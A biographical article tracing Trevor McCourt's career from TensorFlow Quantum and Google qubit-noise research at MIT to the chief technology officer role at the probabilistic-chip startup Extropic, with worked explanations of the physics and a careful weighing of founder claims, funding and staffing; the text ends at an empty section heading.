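# Trevor McCourt: from quantum computing research to co-founding Extropic

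## Engineering at Waterloo and quantum machine learning at Google

Trevor McCourt is an engineer and the chief technology officer of Extropic, a US company that designs computer chips whose circuits deliberately produce random outcomes. McCourt previously worked on quantum computers. In September 2019 they were second author of a paper on quantum machine learning, the training of models that run wholly or partly on quantum circuits with adjustable settings. In March 2020, while still an undergraduate at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada, they were third author of the paper that introduced TensorFlow Quantum (TFQ), Google's open-source library for building models that combine quantum circuits and ordinary neural networks. McCourt then spent a couple of years in Google's quantum hardware laboratory, followed by a period at MIT. By December 2023, when Extropic announced its seed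 funding, McCourt was its chief technology officer, according to BetaKit's *Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic secures over $14 million*. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who started the company in 2022, had drawn McCourt into quantum computing.

### Two kinds of computer

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of the states 0 and 1. Measuring a qubit ends the combination and gives either 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the combination. Several qubits can also share a joint state that can't be described one qubit at a time. Describing n qubits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about a billion for 30 qubits, so ordinary computers struggle to simulate large quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations on qubits.

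Noise means uncontrolled fluctuations in a physical device. In a quantum computer, it disturbs the combinations of 0 and 1 and causes errors, so engineers cool the machine close to absolute zero and shield it. A probabilistic computer needs noise to flip its basic unit at random between 0 and 1. The unit is always in one state or the other, and the designer can set how much of the time it spends in each.

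Such a machine is good for sampling, which means drawing random outcomes with the frequencies that a given probability distribution prescribes. Digital computers also sample, but indirectly. In *Why Thermodynamic Computing is the Future of AI* (2024), an episode of the podcast First Principles, McCourt explained that a digital chip first uses electricity to run a complicated deterministic circuit that produces random-looking bits, then uses more electricity to filter those bits until they follow the desired distribution. He compared this to running an electric heater inside a freezer to reach some temperature in between.

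Energy-based models are one reason sampling matters. Such a model assigns each configuration of its variables a number called an energy and makes low-energy configurations more probable, usually by making probability proportional to e to the power of minus the energy. For example, two bits that tend to agree might have energy 0 when they match and 2 when they differ. The four configurations then have weights of 1, 1, 0.135 and 0.135, and dividing by their sum gives each matching pair a probability of 44% and each mismatched pair 6%. With 300 bits, the sum has more terms than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the practical way to find out which configurations are likely is to draw samples from the model. Training also needs samples, because the usual method lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of what the model produces.

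### From manufacturing to quantum machine learning

*New software combines quantum and classical machine learning*, a University of Waterloo press release of 9 March 2020, lists McCourt, then an undergraduate in the Department of Mechanical and Mechatronics Engineering, as one of five students who worked with Google on TensorFlow Quantum (TFQ). Students in Waterloo's "co-op" system alternate study with paid work terms, and according to the release, the team took turns spending theirs at Google.

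McCourt said on First Principles that they were studying mechanical engineering at Waterloo and working mostly on manufacturing, including a job at the 3D printer maker Formlabs and some work involving linear motors. Then they met Verdon, who asked whether they would like to work on quantum machine learning. McCourt recalled having "no idea what that is" and saying yes because it sounded cool. That project became TFQ. McCourt later moved to Google's hardware laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, where they worked on modelling, calibrating and controlling devices, and studied how noise affects them.

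Neither McCourt nor the university gives a formal degree title or graduation date. BetaKit calls McCourt a Waterloo graduate, "originally a mechanical engineer", so McCourt finished the degree between March 2020 and December 2023. McCourt and Verdon must have met before September 2019, when their first joint paper appeared, but the exact date is missing.

### How TensorFlow Quantum works

Google already had a library for writing quantum circuits, Cirq, and a library for training neural networks, TensorFlow. Researchers who wanted a model with both quantum and classical parts had to connect the two by hand. *TensorFlow Quantum* (Broughton, Verdon et al., 2020) describes a library that connects them and illustrates it with a single-qubit model.

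The task is to tell two groups of qubit states apart. There are 200 examples, with one group clustered around a rotation angle of 1 radian and the other around 4 radians. Current quantum computers cannot take in quantum states, so a short circuit prepares each example on the computer itself. A second, trainable circuit then rotates the qubit by an adjustable angle θ. The computer measures the qubit, repeats the run many times and averages the results. This average is an ordinary number, and it goes into a small neural network that outputs the probability of each group. A loss function compares these probabilities with the correct labels. The software then calculates how the loss would change if each adjustable number in the circuit and the network changed slightly, and adjusts them all to lower the loss.

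The last step is harder than in an ordinary neural network, where the software can trace every intermediate value backwards and compute these rates of change, called gradients, almost exactly. Reading the intermediate state of a real quantum circuit destroys it, so the gradients have to come from further measurements.

Suppose a qubit starts in state 0 and a circuit rotates it by θ. Measurement gives 0 with probability cos²(θ/2) and 1 with probability sin²(θ/2). Score each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, and the long-run average is the difference of those probabilities, which equals cos θ. At θ = π/3, or 60 degrees, three runs in four give 0 and the average is 0.5. To find the slope at that point, run the same circuit a quarter turn ahead and a quarter turn behind, and halve the difference:

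[cos(θ + π/2) − cos(θ − π/2)] / 2 = −sin θ

At θ = π/3 the two shifted averages are −0.87 and +0.87, so the slope is −0.87. This is the parameter-shift rule, and it is exact apart from the random error in the averages. (Broughton and colleagues write it with shifts of π/4 and no halving, because their variable is half the rotation angle.)

A more obvious method would be to shift θ by 0.01 in each direction and compare the two averages, which differ by only 0.017. With 1,000 runs at each setting, the random error in that difference is about 0.04, so the estimated slope is −0.87 ± 1.9, which is useless. With the same 2,000 runs, the quarter-turn shifts give an estimate of −0.87 ± 0.01.

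Training combines the circuit's slope with the slope of the classical part. Suppose the cost is (m + 1)², where m is the measured average, so the cost is lowest when m is −1. At m = 0.5, the cost rises at a rate of 3 for each unit of m. Multiplying 3 by the circuit's slope, −0.87, gives −2.6, the rate at which the cost changes with θ. A training step of size 0.1 therefore raises θ from 1.05 to 1.31, and the average falls from 0.5 to 0.26. In TFQ, the first factor comes from the neural network and the second from the quantum circuit, and the user never has to multiply them.

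TFQ treats circuits as data. TensorFlow passes around written descriptions of circuits, and a single operation sends a whole circuit to a simulator or a quantum processor and gets numbers back. Broughton and colleagues also considered letting quantum states flow through TensorFlow the way numbers do, with each operation transforming the state. They rejected this design partly because every change to a circuit would have meant rebuilding the whole program, and partly because a real processor would have had to hold its fragile state while waiting for instructions one at a time.

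Most of the practical gain was in simulation. On a test of 500 random circuits, TFQ's simulator ran roughly 10 times faster than Cirq at 30 qubits, and roughly 100 times faster when the circuits linked only small groups of qubits. In the August 2021 revision of their paper, Broughton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had proved a speedup from this kind of quantum machine learning on practical classical problems. They also report that several existing quantum models did substantially worse than classical ones beyond 10 to 15 qubits. The same revision includes a method that pairs a quantum circuit with a classical energy-based model, so the library already covered that family of models before Extropic existed.

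### Who founded TensorFlow Quantum, and who maintains it

According to a 2020 account from the University of Waterloo, Verdon and the computer science alumnus Michael Broughton "initially founded" TensorFlow Quantum as a tool for their own research, and Google approached them to build a prototype. Verdon then recruited Evan Peters and Antonio Martinez from the university's Institute for Quantum Computing, and the group "also welcomed" McCourt. All five helped turn the prototype into a full library. Verdon, however, told First Principles that he had "co-founded the TensorFlow Quantum Project with Trevor here".

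The author list fits this order. Broughton is listed first, Verdon second and McCourt third of 29, ahead of Martinez, Peters and everyone the university's release names as part of the Google team. McCourt's position suggests a large contribution, though the contact addresses on the paper belong to Broughton, Verdon and Masoud Mohseni, Google's technical lead for TFQ. BetaKit also distinguishes between their roles, reporting that Verdon helped found the project and McCourt worked on it with him.

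The public code history is limited evidence of what McCourt contributed. ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, counted 766 commits (recorded changes to the code) by 43 contributors in its May 2026 snapshot. Broughton made 281 of them and Martinez at least 109. McCourt's name is not among the 30 contributors listed, and the totals leave exactly one commit for each of the other 13. So McCourt made at most one commit, unless they used one of the handful of pseudonymous accounts. But Verdon's name is absent too, and every account agrees that Verdon was a founder. The public repository dates only from February 2020, a month before the launch. A prototype already existed in 2019, when Verdon, McCourt and colleagues ran the simulations for *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* on "a custom interface" between Cirq and TensorFlow. The public history would not include anything McCourt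 wrote at that stage.

The evidence supports describing McCourt as an "early core contributor." The university's account from the time of the launch contradicts "co-founder," which is based on a remark Verdon made four years later, in an interview to promote the company he and McCourt now run.

The library is still being updated, after long gaps between releases. piwheels' *tensorflow-quantum* page lists a release in July 2022, the next in May 2024, and then none until December 2025, when two versions came out within two weeks and the maintainers withdrew the first. Version 0.7.6 followed in February 2026. ecosyste.ms recorded 83 commits in the year to May 2026, but its concentration score implies that one person made about 64 of them. The TensorFlow project's page for the library carries a notice that it is "not an officially supported Google product".

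### Quantum graph neural networks

The 2019 paper is the earlier and more speculative of McCourt's two joint works with Verdon. Verdon was then at X, the experimental arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, and McCourt was affiliated with Google Research in Venice, California. With four co-authors, they proposed a quantum version of graph neural networks. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them, such as atoms and the bonds between them. Ordinary graph neural networks learn from such data by having each node repeatedly combine information from its neighbours.

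In its simplest form each node of the graph becomes a qubit, and two qubits may interact only if an edge joins them. The circuit is a sequence of Q different operations, and the whole sequence runs P times. Leaving out a sum over several kinds of interaction per edge, the formula is:

```
U   =  ∏ (p = 1 … P)  ∏ (q = 1 … Q)  exp(−i η_pq H_q)

H_q =  Σ (edges j–k)  w_jk O_j O′_k   +   Σ (nodes v)  b_v R_v
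```

H_q is a Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's energy that also governs how its state changes with time, and exp(−i η H) is the change produced by letting the system evolve for a time η. O, O′ and R are operations on single qubits. The first sum covers pairs of qubits joined by an edge of the graph, and the second covers individual qubits. Training adjusts the times η, the interaction strengths w and the single-qubit strengths b. For three qubits in a line, A–B–C, the first sum has a term for A and B and a term for B and C, but none for A and C. Information from A reaches B in one round of interactions and C in two.

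A circuit like this is hard to train when all its settings can vary independently. Large unstructured quantum circuits tend to have "barren plateaus", regions where the gradient is too close to zero to determine its direction from measurements. Verdon and colleagues reduced the number of independent settings by sharing them. In the recurrent version, every repetition uses the same times η. In the convolutional version, all edges share one set of strengths and all nodes share another, so the number of settings doesn't depend on the graph's size.

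They tried the idea on four problems, all in simulation on ordinary computers:

- Learning the rules of a quantum system. The data were states of a set of interacting spins at randomly chosen times, in batches of 15. Training began from a guess in which the spins were densely connected and recovered the true pattern, a ring.
- Preparing a shared quantum state for a network of sensors. On 7 nodes the trained circuit produced a state that responded to a weak signal 7 times as fast as a single qubit would, which is the theoretical limit.
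- Sorting the nodes of small graphs into clusters, with either five qubits or one qubit per node. The evidence is a set of pictures in which neighbouring nodes take similar values.
- Deciding whether two graphs are the same graph with the nodes relabelled. The circuit ran on both graphs, and a statistical test compared the energies that came out. There were 100 pairs of graphs for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. On 15-node graphs the accuracy was 100% with 400 or more samples. On 6-node graphs it ranged from 80% to 100% with 10 or 20 samples and reached 100% with 50.

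The last result is weaker than it sounds. The graphs were random, with each possible edge having a 50% chance of being present. If the non-matching pairs were independent draws, two 15-node graphs would have the same number of edges only about 6% of the time, so a program that only counted edges could have told nearly all of them apart. The paper doesn't compare the quantum graph network with an ordinary one. A laptop can also simulate fifteen qubits easily, since it needs to keep track of only 32,768 numbers. Verdon and colleagues called the results "a promising set of first explorations", which seems about right.

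Later researchers did build on the paper. Sharifi and Shirazi (2026), in a November survey with the same main title, *Quantum Graph Neural Networks*, describe it as the first model to carry the name and the "foundational model" of one of the field's five families of designs. (Researchers had published graph models inspired by quantum physics a year before the paper, but those ran on classical hardware.) The survey traces two of the paper's techniques through much of the later literature: letting the graph set the pattern of interactions, and sharing settings across edges, nodes or repetitions. Sharifi and Shirazi think the paper's main weakness comes from its main idea of building the graph into the circuit, because every new graph then needs a new circuit. Later groups have designed around that.

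In their survey seven years later, Sharifi and Shirazi find that no quantum graph network has beaten a strong classical one on classical graph data, and that most of the evidence still comes from simulations of small graphs. This finding applies to clustering and graph matching, the third and fourth of the 2019 problems. The spin system and the sensor network involve inherently quantum data, so the case for a quantum model is more natural there, but a working version would need real qubits with low enough noise to run it.

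## Measuring noise in Google's qubits from MIT

McCourt's next papers were about noise in real qubits. The main one, *Learning Noise via Dynamical Decoupling of Entangled Qubits* (McCourt, Neill and colleagues, 2022), traces errors in a Google processor to the component that connects neighbouring qubits. McCourt is first author and lists only MIT affiliations, in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science and at a quantum research centre in the Department of Physics. Eight of the ten co-authors were at Google Quantum AI in Santa Barbara. The only other MIT author was Isaac Chuang, who co-wrote the textbook *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*. This is McCourt and Chuang's earliest known paper together.

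McCourt told First Principles that their work in Santa Barbara had included pulse sequences, the timed control signals that the noise study depends on, so the study may have begun before McCourt moved to MIT.

### Other Google papers

McCourt is second of 92 authors on *Accurately computing electronic properties of a quantum ring* (Neill, McCourt and colleagues, 2020), which *Nature* published in June 2021. The team connected 18 qubits in a loop so that they behaved like a tiny wire. They ran circuits with more than 1,400 two-qubit gates (operations on a pair of qubits) and measured the wire's energy levels with an error of about 0.01, where typical energies are about 1.

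They got this accuracy by reading the energies from frequencies. As the circuit repeats, the measured signal oscillates, and each energy level appears as a peak in the signal's frequency spectrum. Noise makes the oscillation die away, which lowers and widens the peaks without moving them. Badly calibrated gates shift the peaks. The team could therefore correct calibration errors separately from the noise, and the noise study used gates calibrated this way.

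The noise study's reference list shows McCourt as an author of two more Google papers. One, from October 2020, describes a simulation of the Fermi–Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons in a material. The other, from February 2021, describes a test of error correction by repeated measurement. In both, McCourt's name is part of a long alphabetical run, so its position doesn't indicate McCourt's contribution.

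### Why the coupler matters

Google's qubits were transmons, superconducting circuits whose frequency depends on the magnetic flux through them. A third tunable circuit, the coupler, sits between two neighbouring qubits. Adjusting its flux changes g, the strength of the qubits' interaction. For the gate in this study, the control system brings the qubits to the same frequency and briefly increases g.

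If one qubit starts in state 1 and the other in state 0, the 1 then passes back and forth between them. The pair has only two states to move between, 01 and 10, so physicists can treat it as a single qubit and picture its state as an arrow turning around an axis. McCourt and colleagues give the speed of turning, or precession frequency, as approximately:

2g + 2δg + δω²/(4g)

Here δg is the fluctuation in the coupling and δω is the fluctuation in the difference between the two qubits' own frequencies. The formula follows from Pythagoras' theorem because the coupling and the frequency difference act at right angles, so the total is the hypotenuse of a triangle with sides 2(g + δg) and δω. Changing the long side, 2(g + δg), changes the hypotenuse by almost the same amount, while the short side, δω, hardly affects it.

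Suppose g is 30 MHz and both fluctuations are 0.1 MHz. The coupler term is then 0.2 MHz, which adds a full turn every 5 microseconds. The qubit term is about 0.00008 MHz, which adds a full turn every 12 milliseconds. During a gate, coupler noise therefore has about 2,400 times the effect of qubit noise of the same size.

The coupler is also more sensitive to magnetic noise than the qubits are. The qubits usually operate where a small change in flux barely alters their frequency, but a gate moves the coupler to a setting where the same change has a much larger effect. That effect grows as the coupling strength g increases, so if the coupler is the main source of noise, the signal should decay faster at stronger coupling.

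### The experiment

McCourt and colleagues tested this on the processor from Google's 2019 "quantum supremacy" experiment. They put a pair of qubits in state 01, ran a series of identical two-qubit gates, and measured which qubit held the 1. They counted only the runs that ended in 01 or 10, because 00 meant the pair had lost its energy to some other process. Each data point averaged 10,000 runs, which leaves a random error of roughly 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

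They then repeated the experiment with refocusing pulses, an old technique from magnetic resonance. Halfway through a block of gates, a quick change in the qubits' frequencies flips the arrow to the opposite side of its starting point. If a coupling error has turned the arrow 20 degrees too far, the flip leaves it 20 degrees behind, and the same error in the second half brings it back. This works only if the error is the same before and after the pulse, so comparing the two experiments separates slow noise from fast noise.

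Without refocusing, the decay rate rose about tenfold as the maximum coupling increased from 10 to 50 MHz. The shape of that increase also agreed with theory. One ratio describing how the coupler's sensitivity grows with g was 0.078 nanoseconds, compared with 0.08 calculated from typical circuit values. This is good evidence that the coupler is the source of the noise, since noise in the individual qubits would not be expected to follow the coupler's sensitivity curve.

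The signal lasted much longer with refocusing, so most of the noise was slow. This fitted the usual assumption of Gaussian 1/f noise, which is strongest at low frequencies and has bell-curve statistics. But the theory also predicts that the decay rate falls with the square root of the number of refocusing pulses. If 37% of the signal survives with two pulses, 61% should survive after the same time with four. In the experiment, the curves for two and four pulses crossed repeatedly and decayed at the same overall rate. They also fell in steps, which Gaussian noise does not easily produce.

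### A single random switch

McCourt and colleagues attributed the steps to random telegraph noise, in which something in the device jumps between two values at random times. Many weak switches of this kind add up to ordinary 1/f noise, unlike a single strong one.

If the switch stays put for a whole run, refocusing cancels its effect. If it flips partway through, the two halves no longer match and the arrow ends up at a more or less random angle. Such runs average out to almost nothing, so the signal depends mainly on the fraction of runs without a flip. For a strong switch and a modest number of pulses, the formula is approximately:

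signal = e^(−γt) × [1 + (nγ/ω) sin(ωt/n)]

Here t is the total time, n is the number of pulses, γ is the rate at which the switch flips, and ω is a frequency set mainly by how strongly the switch affects the coupling. The first factor is the probability that the switch does not flip. The second produces the steps, because the slope of the curve is roughly −γe^(−γt)[1 − cos(ωt/n)], which is zero whenever ωt/n is a multiple of 2π.

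The typical fitted value of 1/γ was 50 microseconds, and in one dataset ω was about 100 times γ. With those numbers, the curve flattens every 6.3 microseconds for two pulses and every 12.6 microseconds for four. The curves cross because their steps have different lengths, but both follow the same overall decay, with about 37% of the signal left after 50 microseconds. Slowing the decay noticeably would take more than 100 pulses in that time. Needing so many is a practical problem for quantum computing, because adding a few more refocusing pulses is a standard remedy for slow noise.

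The model fitted three curves at a time with only two adjustable numbers for the switch, its flip rate and its strength, plus a simple decay for noise in the individual qubits. A second set of measurements covered a range of couplings on one pair of qubits. There the slow switch had a correlation time of about 70 microseconds, and fitting the data also required a fast source of noise in the coupler. The sensitivity ratio was 0.12 nanoseconds, about 50% higher than before, though McCourt and colleagues considered it within the expected range. The evidence for a strong two-state switch is persuasive, but the switch clearly accounted for only part of the noise.

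McCourt and colleagues did not find out what the switch physically was. They saw similar noise on several qubits but had not surveyed the processor systematically. They also could not tell, from measurements on two qubits at a time, whether neighbouring pairs shared one defect or had separate, similar ones. They suggested using sequences on more than two qubits to distinguish these possibilities.

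### Publication and later use

McCourt presented the study at the American Physical Society's March Meeting in Chicago on 15 March 2022. The programme lists him and his colleagues under MIT. The journal version, *Learning noise via dynamical decoupling of entangled qubits* by McCourt, Neill and colleagues, appeared in *Physical Review A* on 22 May 2023 with an additional co-author, Jeffrey Marshall of NASA's Ames Research Center.

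The journal version has the same main result but is more cautious in places, saying that the noise "may require" new methods of reducing errors, where the preprint said it would "demand" them. McCourt and colleagues also answer a possible objection based on echo modulation, an effect in which pairs of interacting spins can produce ripples in refocusing experiments without any random switch. Echo modulation requires pulses that excite both spins at once, whereas this experiment kept a single excitation moving between the qubits.

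Dong and Wang (2025), in *Efficient learning and optimizing non-Gaussian correlated noise in digitally controlled qubit systems*, cite McCourt's paper as an example of noise that standard methods cannot easily describe. Those methods measure how noise at different moments is related, usually considering no more than four moments together, but Dong and Wang write that the noise in McCourt's paper would require far more than ten. They propose measuring only the features of the noise that affect a given control sequence, so the resources required depend on the size of the circuit. They tested the method in simulation and acknowledge that it does not generally scale to large systems.

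### Pendulums and evolving networks

McCourt also wrote about qubits designed to resist noise. *Mechanically Designing Protected Superconducting Qubits* (McCourt, 2024) translates superconducting circuits into springs, pendulums and gears. The manuscript, which lists no affiliation, is dated 29 March 2022, two weeks after the Chicago talk, but McCourt didn't post it until March 2024.

The translation works because the energy stored in a Josephson junction, the key component of these qubits, varies with the cosine of an angle, as a pendulum's does. A transmon is like a pendulum held near its resting position by a stiff spring. Stray electric charge disturbs the qubit only through full rotations, so the stiff spring suppresses this effect. The drawback is that small swings resemble those of an ordinary spring, whose energy levels are evenly spaced. A qubit needs uneven spacing so that a control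 signal can drive one transition without driving the others.

McCourt extends the analogy to the 0–π qubit, a more heavily protected design, by modeling it as two pendulums linked by belts and two differential gearboxes. The model reproduces the circuit's equations, but he leaves open why this arrangement protects the qubit. The manuscript is therefore more useful as an aid to intuition than as a new design method.

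McCourt's second known paper with Chuang was about evolution rather than qubits. *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2023) describes simulated networks of nodes that are either on or off. At each step, a table determines each node's next state from the states of up to three other nodes, and noise then flips that state with a probability of around 1%. The networks had to compute a simple logical function of two inputs, such as AND, and hold the answer until the end. The simulation favoured networks that gave fewer wrong answers and made small random changes to their tables and connections.

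More than 80% of the 150 populations that started from random networks ended with an error rate below that of a single node. The median error rate was almost ten times lower. Most had developed an error-correcting code, even though the simulation rewarded only correct answers. Such a code stores information redundantly so that a few errors don't destroy it. In a typical network, every node took one value when the answer was 0 and the opposite value when it was 1. If noise flipped a node, the others restored it within a step or two.

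McCourt and colleagues argue that the codes also made evolution easier. Networks with a code were as likely to survive three successive changes to their tables as networks without one were to survive a single change, so they could accumulate harmless changes until they reached a better design. Noise helps here, as it does in the probabilistic chips McCourt later worked on, but for a different reason. The result is strong for these small networks, but the paper's broader claim about living things is an extrapolation. *PRX Life* published the work in 2026, according to the reference list of *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026).

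Papers from January 2022 to May 2023 list an MIT address for McCourt, but none gives a job title or degree programme. McCourt may have left before the 2023 papers appeared, since authors often list the institution where they did the work. McCourt told First Principles only that they went to MIT "for a bit". General web searches turn up no MIT thesis or degree record in McCourt's name, but MIT's thesis catalogue would be the place to check.

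## Founding Extropic: roles, money and staff

McCourt was doing PhD work at MIT when Verdon recruited them to Extropic. In its first funding announcement, Extropic (2023) described the topic of that work as the role of noise in computational and living systems, which fits McCourt's MIT papers on qubits and evolving networks. Verdon told First Principles that he had to persuade McCourt to "drop out from MIT", which "took a couple months". McCourt said only that they "got a call from an old friend" and went to help. McCourt seems to have left without the degree, though Verdon is the only source for that.

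### Who founded Extropic, and when

Every source that gives a year puts the founding in 2022. Hemmadi (2026), in *Extropic gets US$75M from U.S. government for more efficient chips*, gives the month as June. In March 2024, Verdon said the company had been founded roughly a year and a half earlier, which would mean about September 2022. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025), a post from late October, dates the company's original bet on energy efficiency to "three years ago".

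The company was first called Qyber, according to BetaKit. IPqwery's *Extropic Corp*, an index of patents and trademarks, lists its present legal name as Extropic Corp. General searches turn up neither an incorporation record nor a Form D, the notice a US company normally files with the Securities and Exchange Commission after selling shares privately. So June 2022 could be the month Verdon registered a company or just the month he started work on one.

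McCourt had probably left Google by January 2022, because their papers list only an MIT address from then on. The earliest firm date for McCourt at Extropic is 4 December 2023, when the company named them as chief technology officer. If Verdon began recruiting only after founding the company, McCourt joined between the summer of 2022 and that announcement.

Sources disagree about whether this makes McCourt a founder. Extropic credited Verdon alone in its 2023 announcement and still called him "founder and CEO" in a July 2026 press release (Extropic, 2026). But Data Center Dynamics, covering the 2023 funding, counted McCourt among the founders, and Extropic's team page, *Thermodynamic PIONEERS*, refers to "our founders" without naming them. Hemmadi writes that Verdon "co-founded" the company but doesn't name another founder.

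Both men say that Verdon started the company and McCourt joined it. "Co-founder" has no legal definition, and startups often give the title to early recruits. It is a fair label for McCourt if it means a member of the original leadership, but it would be misleading if it suggested that the two set up the company together.

### Why McCourt left quantum computing

McCourt gave their reasons in the First Principles interview. (The published transcript doesn't label the speakers, so some attributions depend on context.) The main one was that most phenomena people care about don't involve quantum effects that extend across many atoms. Atoms obey quantum mechanics, but classical models already describe most large objects well. The best-known use for a quantum computer, Shor's algorithm, could break the widely used RSA encryption by factoring large numbers, but McCourt said people can switch to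 a different kind of encryption. Building a large quantum computer was extremely difficult, and it was unclear what anyone would do with one, so McCourt found it "hard to dedicate my life to it".

This explains McCourt's career choice better than it makes a case against quantum computing. Chemists and materials scientists study systems for which classical models fail, and McCourt's Google papers on the quantum ring and the Fermi–Hubbard model were steps towards simulating them. New encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Verdon, who called himself "more of an optimist than Trevor", expected researchers to solve the problems within about 20 years.

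McCourt also objected that every leading design for a quantum computer needs unusual equipment at large scale, such as superconducting circuits or, for machines built from single atoms, "tables and tables of lasers". The supply chains for this equipment are immature. A probabilistic computer needs only a noisy circuit, and the semiconductor industry already knows how to make circuits. McCourt wanted to build something "in this decade". At the time, the only chip Extropic had disclosed was also superconducting and needed extreme cold. Verdon presented it as a first prototype on the way to ordinary silicon.

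McCourt's case for probabilistic chips started from the size of transistors. The random motion of heat disturbs smaller devices more, so engineers who keep shrinking transistors will eventually have to deal with noise. McCourt said this made Extropic's approach feel "inevitable". The physics is sound, but it doesn't by itself make the approach inevitable, because chip designers can also use larger signals or correct errors. Extropic later promoted its chips in its July 2026 release partly because they don't need the smallest transistors. That advantage doesn't depend on transistors continuing to shrink. It is still compatible with McCourt's argument, because the effect of noise depends on its size relative to the signal, and a larger transistor running at very low power can also be noisy.

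McCourt also explained why they didn't want to build a faster version of existing AI chips. Most rival startups were speeding up matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks. By McCourt's estimate, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, spends about 25% of its running time moving data in and out of memory. If a chip speeds up the other 75% by a factor of s, the whole program speeds up by:

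1 / (0.25 + 0.75/s)

A chip that multiplies 10 times as fast makes the program about 3.1 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast multiplier would make the program only 4 times as fast. McCourt concluded that a new chip should take over an entire task, preferably one like sampling that involves a lot of computation for each memory access.

*Z1T* (2026), Extropic's study of a small language model running partly on the company's hardware, estimates that the ordinary digital circuitry beside the probabilistic chip would use about 97% of the energy counted. Making the probabilistic chip more efficient would therefore hardly change the total.

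McCourt kept one working method from Google. They said that in the most successful quantum experiments there, such as the quantum ring experiment, researchers had started with what the qubits did naturally and then looked for a calculation to match. McCourt described Extropic as applying this approach to room-temperature devices that manufacturers can produce in volume. McCourt also said that each physics-based computer is good at something different, and so saw little real competition among these computers. That overlooks competition from digital chips, which customers already own and which can already do sampling, though inefficiently.

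### Who does what

Verdon gave the clearest description of the division of labour when he told First Principles that he was "more on the software side" and left the hardware explanations to McCourt. He described the same split in their quantum careers, with McCourt working on individual qubits and Verdon on algorithms and the machine's overall design. McCourt introduced themselves as "an engineer who got swept into Guillaume's field".

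The patent filings are consistent with this. IPqwery lists McCourt as an inventor on at least four inventions that Extropic filed between July and September 2025, all for physical circuits. One uses a network of adjustable capacitors to produce random voltages with a chosen distribution. Other filings from 2024 and 2025 cover training methods and building blocks for neural networks, and name Verdon and Christopher Chamberland, the company's principal architect, but not McCourt. The division isn't strict, because Verdon is also an inventor on three of McCourt's four.

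Outside the company, Verdon is also a leading figure in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose supporters want technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. They oppose AI safety efforts that would slow development, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes. Critics quoted by Fortune (2023) argue that the movement's contempt for much of society will turn people against growth.

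General searches turn up no statement by McCourt about e/acc, AI risk or AI regulation. In the First Principles interview, only Verdon brings up e/acc, and McCourt's closest comment is that they are "definitely not as online" as Verdon. McCourt's broader remarks about AI were technical, saying that the field is young and that systems in 10 or 20 years may not resemble today's. Reason's 2024 interview *Guillaume Verdon* presents Extropic as part of an effort to keep advanced AI out of the control of any single company or government, but Verdon is the only guest, and being his colleague is not evidence that McCourt agrees.

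### The seed round and the end of secrecy

Extropic announced on 4 December 2023 that it had raised $14.1 million in a seed round, usually a startup's first substantial sale of shares. Steve Jang and his firm Kindred Ventures led the round. The smaller backers Extropic named included seven investment firms: Valor Equity Partners, Weekend Fund, OSS Capital, Marque VC, Julian Capital, HOF Capital and Buckley Ventures.

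More than a dozen individuals also invested. They included:

- founders of AI companies, such as Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang of Cohere, Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity and Amjad Masad of Replit
- Tobias Lütke of Shopify, Scott Belsky of Adobe, Arash Ferdowsi of Dropbox and Chris Prucha of Notion
- the investors Naval Ravikant, Balaji Srinivasan and Garry Tan, who runs the startup programme Y Combinator.

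The New Atlantis names Tan and Prucha among the technology figures whose attention e/acc had caught, but that doesn't show why they invested.

Extropic said it wanted to build a computer for generative AI, which produces text and images. The computer would use natural randomness instead of suppressing it, and this was meant to reduce the need for new power plants. The seed money would speed up the work. Extropic didn't disclose a budget, a timetable, its valuation or the size of the investors' stake.

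According to BetaKit, the technology news site The Information had already reported in the summer of 2023 that Extropic was working on a chip for large language models. In the same month as the funding announcement, *Forbes* identified Verdon as the person behind @BasedBeffJezos, the main e/acc account on X. The announcement contained almost no technical detail, and Fortune still called Extropic a "stealth" startup on 30 December.

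Extropic disclosed technical details in March 2024 through an introductory "litepaper" and the First Principles interview. Verdon said the company had always planned a March release, regardless of the *Forbes* story. In a statement carried by TechPowerUp (2024), Extropic said it was leaving stealth, had made a superconducting prototype, and was led by Verdon as chief executive and McCourt as chief technology officer.

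### Staff and offices

Like Verdon and McCourt, Chamberland came from quantum computing and studied at Waterloo, where he completed a PhD. He worked at Microsoft and then, according to Extropic, led the design of quantum computer architectures at IBM and Amazon Web Services. He had joined Extropic by December 2023 and co-wrote a 2026 company paper. The rest of the 2023 team included people from Meta, Nvidia and the Canadian quantum computing company Xanadu.

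Owen Lockwood, an author of the revised TensorFlow Quantum paper, is another link to McCourt's earlier work. Lockwood's start date and job title are missing from the public record, but *Z1T* and its reference list show that he has become central to the company's research. They cover five company research works from 2026. Lockwood is an author of four, Verdon of all five and McCourt of one. McCourt is listed last on that work, which usually indicates the senior researcher.

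Extropic also seems to have recruited a theorist. One of McCourt's co-inventors on the patents is Jose Nahuel Freitas, apparently the N. Freitas who co-wrote a 2021 paper on the physics of noise in transistor circuits. Extropic cites that paper as background for its pbits, the randomly fluctuating circuits in its chips.

No source gives a dated headcount. startups.gallery, a site that collects job advertisements, lists the company at 1 to 10 people, which looks too low. The five works from 2026 have 22 different authors. Some may be outside collaborators, such as Isaac Chuang of MIT, and the count would leave out engineers who don't write papers.

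Extropic has its headquarters in Waltham, Massachusetts, a short drive west of MIT, and offices in San Francisco, according to the July 2026 release. It was already hiring around Boston by March 2024, when it advertised for an engineer to design analog circuits. Of seven advertisements on startups.gallery from February 2024 to December 2025, six were for Boston and one for San Francisco. The Boston jobs covered most of what a hardware company needs, including embedded software, automated testing and experimental physics. *Z1T* lists its authors in San Francisco. Together, these details suggest that hardware work is concentrated in Massachusetts, though Extropic has also advertised for a machine learning researcher there.

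### The Commerce Department's letter of intent

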